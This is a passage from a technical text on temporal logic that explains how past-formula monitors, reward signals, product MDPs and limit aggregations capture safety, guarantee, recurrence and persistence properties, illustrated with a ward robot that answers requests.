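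Suppose this fails, so that a good cycle C lies inside a bad cycle D. Let s be a state in C, u a word that leads from s once around C, and v a word that leads from s once around D. We begin with any word that leads from the start to s, and then repeat u. If we repeated u forever, the run would visit exactly the states of C infinitely often, so the trace would be in Π = R(Φ) and infinitely many of its prefixes would be in Φ. A new prefix in Φ therefore appears after finitely many repetitions of u. We then insert v once and repeat u until another new prefix in Φ appears, and we continue this way forever.

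The resulting trace has infinitely many prefixes in Φ, so it is in Π. But once its run reaches s, it never leaves D and goes around D infinitely often, so the states it visits infinitely often are exactly those in D. Since D is bad, the automaton rejects the trace. This is a contradiction, because the automaton accepts exactly the traces in Π. The proof uses Φ only to find the next prefix, so it works however complicated Φ is.

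This fact lets us remove the condition "eventually stays in K₁". We form a larger set V₁′ by adding to V₁ every state that lies on some good cycle containing no state of V₁, and we replace K₁ with the empty set. No run can stay in the empty set, so the condition becomes "visits V₁′ infinitely often".

The new automaton accepts the same traces. Let J be the cycle that a run visits infinitely often.

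- If the old automaton accepts, J either meets V₁, and so also V₁′, or is a good cycle that avoids V₁. In the second case all its states were added to V₁′.
- If only the new automaton accepts, J avoids V₁, is not contained in K₁, and includes one of the added states. That state lies on a good cycle C that also avoids V₁. The cycles J and C share a state, so their union is a cycle too. It avoids V₁ and is not contained in K₁, so it is bad. But it contains the good cycle C, which we have just shown to be impossible.

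Repeating this for the other pairs leaves only the conditions "visits V₁′ infinitely often", …, "visits Vₙ′ infinitely often". The states and transitions are unchanged, so each state keeps its past formula. If vᵢ is the past formula for "now in Vᵢ′", the property is GF v₁ ∧ … ∧ GF vₙ.

We still have to merge these into one GF. The formula GF(v₁ ∧ v₂) would be too strong, since v₁ and v₂ might hold infinitely often but never at the same step. Manna and Pnueli use

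GF v₁ ∧ GF v₂ ≡ GF(v₂ ∧ Y((¬v₂) S v₁)).

The past formula on the right is true at each step where v₂ holds for the first time after a step with v₁. If v₁ and v₂ both hold infinitely often, there are infinitely many such steps. Conversely, if there are infinitely many such steps, v₁ must hold infinitely often, because each has its own step with v₁ at or after the previous step with v₂. For example, if v₁ holds at positions 0, 2, 4, … and v₂ at 1, 3, 5, …, the merged formula is true at every odd position. Merging the remaining conditions one at a time gives a single GF p.

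For the robot, V = {*answer*} and K = {*answer*, *clear*}. The only cycle that avoids *answer* and stays in K is {*clear*}, where the robot waits forever with no request open. This cycle is good, so the construction adds *clear* to V, and the condition becomes "visits *answer* or *clear* infinitely often". The past formula for these two states is (¬r) wS a, so the construction returns GF((¬r) wS a), the same normal form already found by hand.

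The stricter requirement that from some step on no request is ever open shows where the argument needs its assumption. The states are the same, but now V is empty and K = {*answer*, *clear*}. The cycle {*answer*} is good, but the larger cycle {*answer*, *open*}, in which requests keep coming and the robot answers each one a step later, is bad. By the main step, this requirement is not a recurrence property. If one moved the states of K into V anyway, the new automaton would wrongly accept {r}, {a}, {r}, {a}, …

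The persistence case again follows by taking complements. If Π is a persistence property, its complement is a recurrence property expressible in LTL. Some formula GF p therefore expresses the complement, so FG ¬p expresses Π.

### Different past formulas for the same property

The theorem guarantees that some past formula p exists, but p is never unique. For safety, the proof uses "the prefix can still be extended to a good trace", which defines Pref(Π). This is the smallest possible choice because Pref(Π) is contained in every Φ with A(Φ) = Π.

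Suppose someone gives the robot two rules that conflict: answer one step after every request, and never answer. The robot can obey both only if no request ever comes in. Written down directly, the rules give p = ¬a ∧ (Y r → a). Here are three past formulas on the trace ∅, {r}, ∅, ∅, …

| Past formula | Values from position 0 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬a ∧ (Y r → a) | 1 1 0 1 … | The robot breaks no rule at this step. |
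| H(¬a ∧ (Y r → a)) | 1 1 0 0 … | The robot has broken no rule so far. |
| H(¬a ∧ ¬r) | 1 0 0 0 … | The robot can still obey both rules forever. |

With G in front, all three express the same property, but they become false at different times. The last is the smallest choice, and it becomes false as soon as the request comes in, one step before the robot breaks a rule.

For guarantee properties the order is reversed. If Π = E(Φ), every finite sequence in Φ guarantees Π, so the largest possible Φ is the set of all finite sequences that guarantee Π. For F a, the formula O a defines this set, while a holds only at the steps where an answer comes.

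For recurrence, GF p and GF(p ∨ Y p) express the same property. The formula p ∨ Y p is true exactly at the steps where p holds and the steps right after them, so it holds infinitely often exactly when p does. If p is true at every fourth step, p ∨ Y p is true at half of all steps. This difference doesn't change whether the trace satisfies the property, but it would affect a learner that adds up a reward of 1 for each step at which the formula inside GF is true.

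For a recurrence property R(Φ), there is in general no smallest or largest Φ that defines it. A past formula can describe any single finite sequence by giving the letter at each position and marking the first position with ¬Y true. Adding one sequence to Φ or removing one changes the number of each trace's prefixes in Φ by at most one, so R(Φ) stays the same. One can therefore shrink Φ unless it is empty and enlarge it unless it contains every finite sequence. The same is true for persistence.

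### Properties that involve counting

The theorem assumes that LTL can express the property, which is not true of some simple safety properties. A well-known example requires a fact to hold at every even position, with no condition on the odd ones. For the robot, this means answering at positions 0, 2, 4, and so on. This is a safety property because any violation occurs at some even position and nothing later can undo it. An automaton can check it by tracking whether the current position is even or odd, but repeatedly reading the word {a} then moves the automaton back and forth between two states, which is a counter.

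No past formula p makes G p express this property. If the robot answers at every step, the truth values of all subformulas of p eventually stop changing, by the argument about repeated words. Choose i large enough that they have settled after i answers. Take two traces in which the robot answers at every step except one, where the letter is ∅. The ∅ comes after i answers in the first trace and after i + 1 in the second. The subformulas have the same values in both traces just before the ∅, and the traces continue identically, so p has the same values from the ∅ on. If G p expressed the property, p would also be true at every step before the ∅ in both traces, because the trace in which the robot always answers has the property. So G p would hold on both traces or on neither. But the ∅ is at an even position in one and an odd position in the other, so exactly one of them has the property.

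Future operators don't help either. Boker and colleagues prove an extended form of a theorem that Pierre Wolper published in 1983. An LTL formula with temporal operators nested at most n deep cannot distinguish two traces that differ only in how many times a finite word repeats at some point, as long as it repeats more than n times in both. Gastin's lamp gives a similar case when a single button switches it on and off. Whether the lamp is on depends on whether the number of presses so far is odd or even, which no past formula can express.

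The limit comes only from describing states by past formulas. The arguments about hopeful states and good cycles work for any deterministic automaton of this kind, with or without a counter. They show that if such an automaton recognises a property in one of the four classes, a finite automaton can recognise a suitable set Φ. Manna and Pnueli prove the theorem in this form and credit most of it to Landweber.

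Writing such sets as formulas requires a stronger language about the past. Aminof and colleagues note that their results extend to all properties that finite automata can recognise on infinite traces if past-time linear dynamic logic replaces past LTL. In that logic, a formula can require the prefix to match a regular expression. To require a at every even position, the expression describes any number of letter pairs, each a letter with a followed by any letter, and then at most one more letter with a. Alternatively, if each letter also contains a fact e that is true exactly at even positions, the ordinary formula G(e → a) is enough.

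## The past formula as a reward signal on a finite monitor

Rewarding a learner with the truth value of a past formula requires computing that value at every step without rereading the growing history. As in the robot's table of past formulas, p S q holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and p S q held at the previous step. The monitor can therefore store one bit, the previous value of p S q, instead of the whole history.

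### One bit for each temporal operator

Every subformula that begins with a temporal operator gets its own bit. The table shows how to compute the subformula's value from the bit, what to store for the next step, and the bit's initial value.

| Subformula | Value now | Bit for the next step | Starting bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y p | bit | value of p | 0 |
| wY p | bit | value of p | 1 |
| p S q | q ∨ (p ∧ bit) | its own value | 0 |
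| p wS q | q ∨ (p ∧ bit) | its own value | 1 |
| O p | p ∨ bit | its own value | 0 |
| H p | p ∧ bit | its own value | 1 |

The starting bits give the right values at position 0.

When a new letter arrives, the monitor does three things:

1. It computes the value of every subformula, shortest first. The letter gives the values of the basic facts, and the table gives those of the temporal subformulas.
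2. It outputs the value of the whole formula as the signal b_t, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
3. It overwrites all the bits.

The monitor has to overwrite its stored bits last. If the bit for Y a already held the new value of a when the monitor read it, Y a would mean the same as a.

Thiébaux and colleagues work through a nested example, O(x S (y ∨ Y z)) for three basic facts x, y and z. It has three temporal operators. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the bits for O, S and Y, the value now is

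y ∨ t₃ ∨ (x ∧ t₂) ∨ t₁,

which contains no temporal operators at all. Such a list of update rules is about as long as the formula itself, and Aminof and colleagues note that one can write it down in linear time.

*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) described a program that turns a past formula into monitoring code of this kind, for testing software at NASA. The generated code keeps two bits for every subformula, temporal or not, and runs in time proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula. Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* reduced the memory to an amount proportional to the number of past operators.

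The 2002 rules need two changes before they can be reused here. First, Havelund and Roşu assume that a monitor may start when the program is already running and that nothing changed before then, so Y p has the value of p at the first letter. Under that convention, "the robot has never answered at two consecutive steps" is false as soon as a trace begins with {a}, and ¬Y true no longer marks position 0. Second, their printed rule for weak since mistakenly refers to the strong since at the previous step. Taken literally, it would make (¬r) wS a false at the second step of ∅, ∅, …, even though no request has come in.

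### The idle/pending monitor

The past formula for the ward robot's main requirement is (¬r) wS a, which means "no request is open". It has one temporal operator, so the monitor has one bit and two states, *idle* when the bit is 1 and *pending* when it is 0. The monitor starts in *idle*.

| Current state | Signal | Next on ∅ | Next on {r} | Next on {a} or {r, a} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *idle* | 1 | *idle* | *pending* | *idle* |
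| *pending* | 0 | *pending* | *pending* | *idle* |

The three-state automaton in the proof of the normal forms has separate states *answer* and *clear* because its acceptance condition also refers to *a*. For the signal alone, the two states are interchangeable, because both give 1 and each letter leads from both to the same next state.

| Position | Letter | State before | State after | Signal |
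|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | *idle* | *idle* | 1 |
| 1 | {r} | *idle* | *pending* | 0 |
| 2 | ∅ | *pending* | *pending* | 0 |
| 3 | {r} | *pending* | *pending* | 0 |
| 4 | {a} | *pending* | *idle* | 1 |
| 5 | {r, a} | *idle* | *idle* | 1 |
| 6 | {r} | *idle* | *pending* | 0 |
| 7 | {a} | *pending* | *idle* | 1 |

The answer at position 4 closes both earlier requests, as it does under G(r → F a). If every request needed its own answer, the monitor would have to count the open requests, which no finite monitor can do if their number is unbounded.

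### Running the monitor alongside the environment

Let the environment be an MDP as defined earlier, with actions now written c. Let δ(m, ℓ) be the state that the monitor reaches from state m on letter ℓ, and let out(m) be its signal in state m. The *product* is the following MDP:

- Its states are the pairs (s, m).
- Its initial state is (s₀, δ(m_start, L(s₀))), where m_start is the monitor's starting state.
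- The probability of moving from (s, m) to (s′, m′) under action c is P(s, c, s′) if m′ = δ(m, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.
- The reward in (s, m) is out(m).

The actions are those of the environment, and the monitor adds no randomness, because s′ and m together determine m′.

**In the product, the signal is a function of the current state.** Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any run of the environment, and let m_t be the monitor's state after reading L(s₀), …, L(s_t). The product starts in (s₀, m₀) by definition. If it is in (s_t, m_t) and the environment moves to s_{t+1}, the product moves to (s_{t+1}, δ(m_t, L(s_{t+1}))), which is (s_{t+1}, m_{t+1}). By induction, the product is in (s_t, m_t) at every step t. The past formula holds at t exactly when out(m_t) = 1, so the signal b_t = out(m_t) depends only on the current pair. The transition probabilities also depend only on the current pair and the action,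 so the product with this reward is an ordinary MDP.

On the environment state alone, the proof fails, and so does the claim. Suppose the state is just the robot's location. Requests come in at the desk, with letter {r}, and the robot answers at the bedside, with letter {a}. The corridor between them has letter ∅. The robot starts in the corridor and walks back and forth between desk and bedside:

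| Position | Location | Monitor | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | corridor | *idle* | 1 |
| 1 | desk | *pending* | 0 |
| 2 | corridor | *pending* | 0 |
| 3 | bedside | *idle* | 1 |
| 4 | corridor | *idle* | 1 |

In the corridor, the signal is 1 on the way to the desk and 0 on the way to the bedside, so it depends on more than the location. The product separates the two cases as (corridor, *idle*) and (corridor, *pending*). Only four of the six possible pairs occur, because arriving at the desk always leads to *pending* and arriving at the bedside always leads to *idle*.

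A learner that works from camera images has the same difficulty. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes a navigation task modelled on Minecraft, in which the current image shows the item the agent is on but not those it has already visited. Adding the automaton's state to the image makes the reward Markovian.

Changing the state space does not limit what the robot can achieve. Each run of the environment corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability under corresponding policies, so every requirement keeps its satisfaction probability. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove similarly proved in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that, for discounted rewards, an optimal policy for the enlarged process yields an optimal policy for the original one. The robot doesn't need to observe anything new, because it sees the environment state at each step and can work out the monitor state from that.

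### When the monitor reads each letter

The product is defined so that the monitor reads L(s₀) before the first action and each later letter on arrival in its state. The reward in a state therefore already takes that state into account. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same timing.

A natural programming mistake is to start the product in (s₀, m_start), so that the monitor never reads the first letter. Suppose a day opens with a request that nobody ever answers. The trace is {r}, ∅, ∅, … and the correct signal is 0, 0, 0, … With this mistake, the monitor stays in *idle* and outputs 1, 1, 1, …, so the run appears to satisfy the requirement.

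The monitor can also read the letter of the state that the robot is leaving, which is how De Giacomo and colleagues define their product. On {r}, {a}, ∅, ∅, … the correct signal is 0, 1, 1, 1, …, but out(m) in their product would be 1, 0, 1, 1, …, one step late. The delay is harmless for their purposes, because they only ask which states a run visits infinitely often. It would matter in training episodes that stop at the first answer, because the monitor would never read the last letter and a robot that had just achieved F a would get no reward for it. Using out(δ(m, L(s))) as the reward in (s, m) fixes this, and the reward is still a function of the product state.

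Many learning programs also give a reward only after an action, and so leave out b₀. No policy can influence b₀, so omitting it changes a sum of rewards only by a constant. But it also removes one of the conditions for "always". On the trace {a}, ∅, ∅, … the formula a → O r is false at position 0 and true at every later position, so a program that ignores b₀ would miss the only violation of G(a → O r).

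### How large the monitor has to be

A monitor for a past formula with k temporal operators needs k bits, which can take 2^k combinations of values. These bits don't always determine the current signal. For Y a, the stored bit is the current value of a, but the signal is the value of a one step ago, which the monitor has just overwritten. Adding the current value of the whole formula to the state solves this and gives at most 2^(k+1) states. If the outermost operator is S, O, H or wS, its bit is the signal, so 2^k states suffice, as in the idle/pending monitor.

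*Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) derives a bound of the same kind by a different method. It replaces each past operator with its future counterpart and builds an automaton that reads the sequence backwards. The result has at most 2^O(n) states for a past formula of length n, exponentially fewer than in the worst case for future formulas on finite sequences.

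Some short formulas need this many states. Y applied n times to a holds when a held exactly n steps ago, and its smallest monitor has 2^(n+1) states. For n = 3, if the last four values of a are 0, 1, 1, 0, oldest first, the signal is 0 now and will be 1, 1 and 0 at the next three steps, whatever letters arrive. Values before the start count as 0. Two histories whose last four values differ therefore give different signals now or within the next three steps, so they can't share a monitor state. All 16 patterns can occur, so the monitor needs 16 states.

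Bacchus and colleagues count only 2^n for the same formula. The two figures are consistent because Bacchus and colleagues count the labels that a single environment state may need, and that state already determines whether *a* holds now. For n = 3, each environment state can occur with only eight of the 16 monitor states.

The argument about the 16 patterns works for any past formula p. Call two prefixes u and v *equivalent* if, for every finite sequence w, including the empty one, u followed by w end-satisfies p exactly when v followed by w does. A monitor cannot be in the same state after two prefixes that are not equivalent, since it would then give the same signal after both continuations. Conversely, one state for each group of equivalent prefixes is enough. If u and v are equivalent, they remain so after one more letter, so the group and the letter determine the next group. The smallest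 monitor therefore makes only those distinctions between histories that can still affect the signal. (It may need an extra starting state for the moment before the first letter.)

The bits can distinguish much more than that. In O(x S (y ∨ Y z)), six of the eight combinations of bits can occur, but the smallest monitor has three states:

- The formula has already become true, and it stays true forever.
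- It is still false, but z holds now, so it will be true at the next step.
- It is still false, and z does not hold now.

The operator S and its fact x are irrelevant, because O requires only that y ∨ Y z has held at some step so far, and this is true whenever x S (y ∨ Y z) holds.

The environment can rule out further combinations. Bacchus and colleagues consider a reward for one fact holding now if another held two steps ago. For the ward robot, this would be a ∧ YY r, "answer now, request two steps ago". The formula's monitor needs eight states and the simple ward environment has four, one for each letter, but only 12 of the 32 pairs can occur. If the robot isn't answering now, the signal is 0 and the label only has to record whether a request came in one step ago, so each of these two environment states needs two labels. If the robot is answering, the label also has to record whether a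 request came in two steps ago, so each of the other two environment states needs four.

Thiébaux and colleagues describe an environment where even less needs to be recorded. The reward formula has the same shape, d ∧ YY c, but once c is true while d is false, no action can change either fact again. The reward is then out of reach, so there is no point in recording when c held. Bacchus and colleagues have a procedure that detects such cases in advance, though its number of iterations can be exponential in the size of the formulas. They say that it produces the smallest possible process, but Thiébaux and colleagues report problems with that claim from their experiments. Bacchus and colleagues also mention an alternative, which is to build the larger process first and then merge equivalent states by a standard automaton method. This takes time polynomial in the size of the larger process.

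### From payments for past formulas to reward automata

Bacchus and colleagues wanted a convenient way to reward an agent for behaviour that extends over time, such as bringing coffee only after someone has asked for it, rather than a way to express requirements on infinite runs. A designer lists past formulas with a reward for each, and at every step the agent receives the rewards for all the formulas that hold. They chose past formulas because "rewards should be earned based on what has actually happened".

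Much of their paper concerns what it can mean to reward a goal g. The next table compares four of their formulas on a trace where g holds at positions 1, 2, 5 and 7. Each formula gives a reward of 1 when it holds. The last formula rewards the agent only if g did not hold during the previous k steps, here with k = 2.

| Payment | Past formula | Signal from position 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever g holds | g | 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 | 4 |
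| Only the first time | g ∧ ¬Y O g | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Ever after | O g | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 7 |
| At most once every k steps | g ∧ ¬(Y g ∨ YY g) | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 2 |

The first formula makes it worthwhile to stay in the goal. Under the last formula, an agent that stays there is rewarded only once, because every later step has g in its recent past. To be rewarded again, it has to leave the goal for at least k steps and come back.

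They also have formulas for responding to commands, including variants with a deadline or with larger rewards for faster responses. To reward only the first response after a command, they use a formula that becomes a ∧ Y((¬a) S r) on the ward. Its signal is 1 only when an answer follows a request, whereas the idle/pending monitor's signal is 1 throughout a quiet day. If the robot answers a request in the same step, the formula still counts the request as waiting and so rewards the next answer, even if no request corresponds to it. Replacing r with r ∧ ¬a prevents this.

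To turn a problem with such rewards into an ordinary MDP, Bacchus and colleagues use *regression*, which computes what must have held one step earlier for a formula to hold now. Regressing (¬r) wS a gives "true" if the current letter contains a, "false" if it is {r}, and the formula itself if it is ∅. In the same three cases, the idle/pending monitor goes to *idle*, goes to *pending*, or stays in its current state. A later version of the method, from 1997, stores one variable for each temporal subformula instead of listing the states, and the planning algorithm determines which variables matter.

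Thiébaux and colleagues (2006) built the first reported software for such methods and compared them experimentally. They also proposed a language with future operators and a special symbol for "the reward comes now". They aimed to construct states only as a search reached them, without first enumerating the whole enlarged process. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, remark that the 2006 language is less intuitive than past formulas and has a more complicated semantics. In their own method, they attach rewards instead to formulas that can contain regular expressions and so also cover properties that involve counting. They translate each formula into a smallest automaton and combine these automata with the environment. To add another reward, the designer has to build and minimise only the automaton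 for that reward.

By then the automaton had become more important than the logic it came from. *Reward machines*, which *DeepDFA* uses, are automata that specify the reward directly and make the task's stages available to the learner. Adalat and colleagues compile a formula for each of several agents into a *reward automaton* and run all the automata together with the environment. They use formulas about finite episodes and give a reward only at the end, 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The expected undiscounted reward is therefore the probability that the formula is satisfied. Constructing the automaton can take doubly exponential time in the worst case, but they note that existing tools need only milliseconds for typical objectives.

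An endless run has no final step at which to give such a reward, but the monitor still provides b₀, b₁, b₂, … as a Markovian reward in the product. For Bacchus and colleagues, the discounted sum of such rewards was the objective itself. When the objective is instead a temporal requirement, the Markov property doesn't guarantee that the sum agrees with it. On the trace in the table of payments, g ∧ ¬Y O g earns 1 and O g earns 7, although F(g ∧ ¬Y O g) and F(O g) both express that g holds at least once.

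## Which aggregation of the signal each class requires

F p depends only on the largest value of the signal b₀, b₁, b₂, … of p. The signals of g ∧ ¬Y O g and O g have different sums, but the largest value is 1 in both. Each of the other normal forms also has a matching *aggregation*, a rule that turns the whole signal into one number.

### Infimum, supremum and the two limits

For a signal of zeros and ones, the infimum inf b is the smallest value that occurs and the supremum sup b the largest. The limit superior and limit inferior apply these two operations to the part of the signal from step n on, for every n:

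lim sup b = inf over n of (sup of b_t for t ≥ n),

lim inf b = sup over n of (inf of b_t for t ≥ n).

If the signal has finitely many values, lim sup b is the largest value that occurs infinitely often and lim inf b is the smallest (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010, *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages*).

**On every trace, the truth values of G p, F p, GF p and FG p are inf b, sup b, lim sup b and lim inf b**, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The proof takes the four forms in turn:

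- inf b is 1 exactly when no b_t is 0, which means that p holds at every position.
- sup b is 1 exactly when some b_t is 1, which means that p holds at some position.
- The supremum from step n on is 1 exactly when p holds at some position t ≥ n. The infimum of these suprema is 1 exactly when this is true for every n, which is the meaning of GF p.
- The infimum from step n on is 1 exactly when p holds at every position t ≥ n. The supremum of these infima is 1 exactly when this is true for some n, which is the meaning of FG p.

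G corresponds to an infimum and F to a supremum, and nested operators correspond to aggregations nested in the same order. We can also state these facts as counts by calling a step with signal 1 a *hit* and a step with signal 0 a *miss*.

| Class | Normal form | Aggregation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | infimum | no misses |
| Guarantee | F p | supremum | at least one hit |
| Recurrence | GF p | limit superior | infinitely many hits |
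| Persistence | FG p | limit inferior | finitely many misses |

No two of the aggregations are interchangeable. The next table applies them to five signals that the formula (¬r) wS a ("no request is open") can produce on the ward. The last column gives the long-run average, the limit of (b₀ + … + b_{n−1})/n as n grows.

| Signal | What happens on the ward | inf | sup | lim sup | lim inf | Average |
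|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 … | No request ever comes in. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 1 1 … | The robot answers the only request one step late. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 0 0 … | A request comes in at step 1 and stays open. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 1 … | Requests and answers alternate. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Requests come in at all other steps, and the robot answers at these. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

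The early miss separates the infimum from the other three aggregations, the early hit separates the supremum from both limits, and the alternating signal separates the limits from each other. The last two signals have the same value under each of the four aggregations but different averages. In the last signal, every request still gets an answer, though the waits grow without bound.

Changing finitely many values of a signal can change its infimum or supremum, but never either limit.

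### The expected aggregate

The aggregate of the signal is 1 on runs that satisfy the property and 0 on all others, so its expected value under a fixed policy is the probability of satisfying the property. For recurrence, E[lim sup b] = Pr(π ⊨ GF p), and analogous equations hold for the other three classes.

It is essential to aggregate each run first and take the expectation afterwards. Consider the ward robot that always tries, where an answer comes at each step with probability 0.8 and a request with probability 0.1. A request is open after a step if no answer came and either a request came in at that step or one was already open. If x_t is the probability that a request is open at step t, then

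x_{t+1} = 0.2 · (0.1 + 0.9x_t).

Starting from x₀ = 0, this rises towards 0.02/0.82, about 0.024. The expected signal therefore falls from 1 towards about 0.976, which is its infimum, limit inferior and limit superior. The satisfaction probabilities differ from this value. At every step the chance of a miss is at least 0.02, whatever happened before, so the robot misses infinitely often with probability 1. G p and FG p therefore have probability 0. GF p has probability 1.

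*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2006 reinforcement learning method by Quah and Quek for maximising the largest reward contained this mistake, because it wrongly exchanged expectation and maximum and so in effect optimised the maximum of the expected rewards.

Counting hits and misses also connects recurrence to guarantee and persistence to safety. Manna and Pnueli describe "infinitely many hits" as the intersection of the guarantee properties "at least one hit", "at least two hits" and so on. For a fixed policy, the probability of GF p is therefore the limit of the probability of at least k hits as k grows. By duality, the probability of FG p is the limit of the probability of the safety property "at most k misses".

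### Latched signals

A signal is *latched* if it changes at most once, as the signals of H p and O p do.

If a latched signal has the value z from step T on, its limit inferior, limit superior and long-run average all equal z. The average equals z because the first T steps change the average over n steps by at most T/n. For H p, z is also the infimum of the signal, and for O p it is the supremum. G p is therefore equivalent to both GF H p and FG H p, and F p is equivalent to both GF O p and FG O p.

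For example, a → O r ("no answer before the first request") has the signal 0, 1, 1, 1, … on the trace {a}, ∅, ∅, … Its average is 1, although G(a → O r) is false. The signal of H(a → O r) is 0 throughout, so its average is 0. Conversely, on a trace with a single answer, F a is true but a has an average of 0, while O a has an average of 1. One aggregation is still unsuitable in each case. The supremum of H p doesn't give the truth value of G p, because H p may start at 1 and drop later, and the infimum of O p doesn't give that of F p, because O p may start at 0 and rise later.

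Latching a monitor's signal means redirecting some transitions. For requirements on some prefix, De Giacomo and colleagues turn every state with signal 1 into a sink, a state the automaton never leaves. For requirements on all prefixes, they do this to the states with signal 0. A separate starting state prevents the monitor from latching before it reads any input. The idle/pending monitor starts in *idle*, which has signal 1. Without a separate starting state, turning *idle* into a sink would make the monitor accept {r}, ∅, ∅, … for F((¬r) wS a), although a request is open at every step.

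Latching doesn't work for properties such as GF a. If the limit of some H q or O q gave the truth value of GF a, then GF a would be equivalent to G q or F q and would therefore be a safety or guarantee property, but it is neither.

### Optimality equations for safety and guarantee

The best satisfaction probability is the highest expected aggregate that any policy can achieve in the product of environment and monitor. Let x and y be states of a finite product, b(x) the signal in x, and P(x, c, y) the probability of moving from x to y under action c. Let v(x) be the highest probability of having no misses from x on, and w(x) the highest probability of at least one hit, both counting x itself. Then

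v(x) = b(x) · max over c of Σ_y P(x, c, y) v(y),

w(x) = 1 if b(x) = 1, and otherwise w(x) = max over c of Σ_y P(x, c, y) w(y).

There is no discount factor, and these equations can have several solutions. Setting v to 0 everywhere always solves the first, and setting w to 1 everywhere always solves the second. **The correct values are the greatest solution between 0 and 1 for safety, and the least for guarantee.**

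Suppose the robot has one open request. It can wait, which changes nothing, or try to answer it. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, has no effect with probability 0.15 and breaks the robot with probability 0.05. The states are *waiting*, *answered* and *broken*, and the robot never leaves the last two.

For the safety requirement "never break", v(*broken*) = 0, and the equation for *answered* is v(*answered*) = v(*answered*). The least solution is 0 everywhere. The greatest solution has v = 1 in both *waiting* and *answered*, which is correct because the robot can wait forever.

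For the guarantee "answer at some point", w(*answered*) = 1 and

w(*waiting*) = max(w(*waiting*), 0.8 + 0.15 w(*waiting*) + 0.05 w(*broken*)).

The equation for *broken* does not restrict w(*broken*), so the least solution sets it to 0, which gives w(*waiting*) = 0.8/0.85, about 0.94. The greatest solution is 1 everywhere, even though a broken robot cannot answer.

We can prove both claims by looking a limited number of steps ahead. For safety, we start with v₀ = 1 everywhere and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation. After n rounds, v_n(x) is the highest probability of no miss in the first n steps from x. These values decrease to a limit v*, which solves the equation. No policy can do better than v*, because avoiding misses forever requires avoiding them for n steps, for every n. A policy that always picks an action attaining the maximum for v* achieves this bound, because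 its probability of avoiding misses for any n steps is at least v*. Any solution with values between 0 and 1 is at most v₀ and, by induction, at most every v_n, so v* is the greatest such solution.

For guarantee, the iteration starts with w₀ = 0 outside the states with signal 1. Then w_n is the highest probability of reaching a state with signal 1 within n steps, and it increases to the least solution. In the example, the estimates for *waiting* are 0, 0.8, 0.92, 0.938, 0.941 and so on.

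Finding the policy is harder for guarantee than for safety. In *waiting*, both actions attain the maximum, the correct value 0.94, because waiting keeps the robot in a state of that value. But a robot that always waits never answers, so the policy must choose a maximising action with a positive chance of bringing the robot closer to a hit.

### End components for recurrence and persistence

One more step at the beginning never changes a limit, so the best probability V of GF p or FG p satisfies

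V(x) = max over c of Σ_y P(x, c, y) V(y).

The signal doesn't appear in this equation, and every constant solves it. The signal has to enter through the part of the product where a run ends up.

An *end component* is a set U of product states together with some allowed actions in each, at least one per state, such that no allowed action can lead out of U and the allowed actions connect every state of U to every other. De Giacomo and colleagues use two facts about end components, which go back to Luca de Alfaro's 1997 thesis:

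- Under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component, with probability 1. If the run takes an action infinitely often in some state, then with probability 1 it also reaches each of that action's possible outcomes infinitely often, so none of them can lie outside the set.
- Inside an end component, a policy can stay forever and visit every state infinitely often with probability 1. It can pick an allowed action at random at each step. Each state then has some fixed minimum chance of being next within a bounded number of steps, and missing it forever has probability 0.

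An end component is *accepting* for recurrence if at least one of its states has signal 1, and for persistence if all of them do. From an accepting end component, the policy can satisfy the property with probability 1, and a run that satisfies the property ends up in such a component, except with probability 0. The highest probability of satisfying the property is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, which is the least solution of the guarantee equation with these components as the target.

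Suppose the always-busy ward has an exit to a storeroom where no requests come in. The robot can leave whenever no request is open. With probability 0.7 it reaches the storeroom and stays there, and with probability 0.3 it gets stuck on the way with a new request it can never answer. If it stays on the ward, it has infinitely many hits and infinitely many misses.

| Policy | "No request is open" infinitely often | "No request is open" from some point on |
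|---|---|---|
| Stay and always try | 1 | 0 |
| Leave at the start | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With the exit action excluded, the ward is an accepting end component for recurrence but not for persistence. The two requirements therefore call for opposite decisions, even though they share the same monitor and signal.

To find the accepting end components for persistence, one can delete all states with signal 0 and all actions that might lead to them, then look for end components in what remains. De Giacomo and colleagues instead turn persistence into recurrence. They give the automaton a second copy of its signal-1 states, and the policy chooses when to jump into that copy. After the jump, a single signal of 0 makes the run fail. This does not reduce the policy's chance of success, because it can delay the jump until it reaches a region where it can avoid signal 0 with probability 1.

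In all four classes, the policy can choose its action from the current product state alone, without randomising. For safety, it takes an action that maximises the right-hand side of the equation. For guarantee, that action must also make progress towards a hit. For recurrence and persistence, the policy heads for an accepting end component in the same way. Once there, it keeps heading for the nearest hit (recurrence) or takes any allowed action (persistence). Chatterjee and Henzinger (2008), in *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives*, note that such policies are optimal for both limits even against an opponent who makes some of the moves. In the original environment, the robot may still need memory, but only to track the monitor state.

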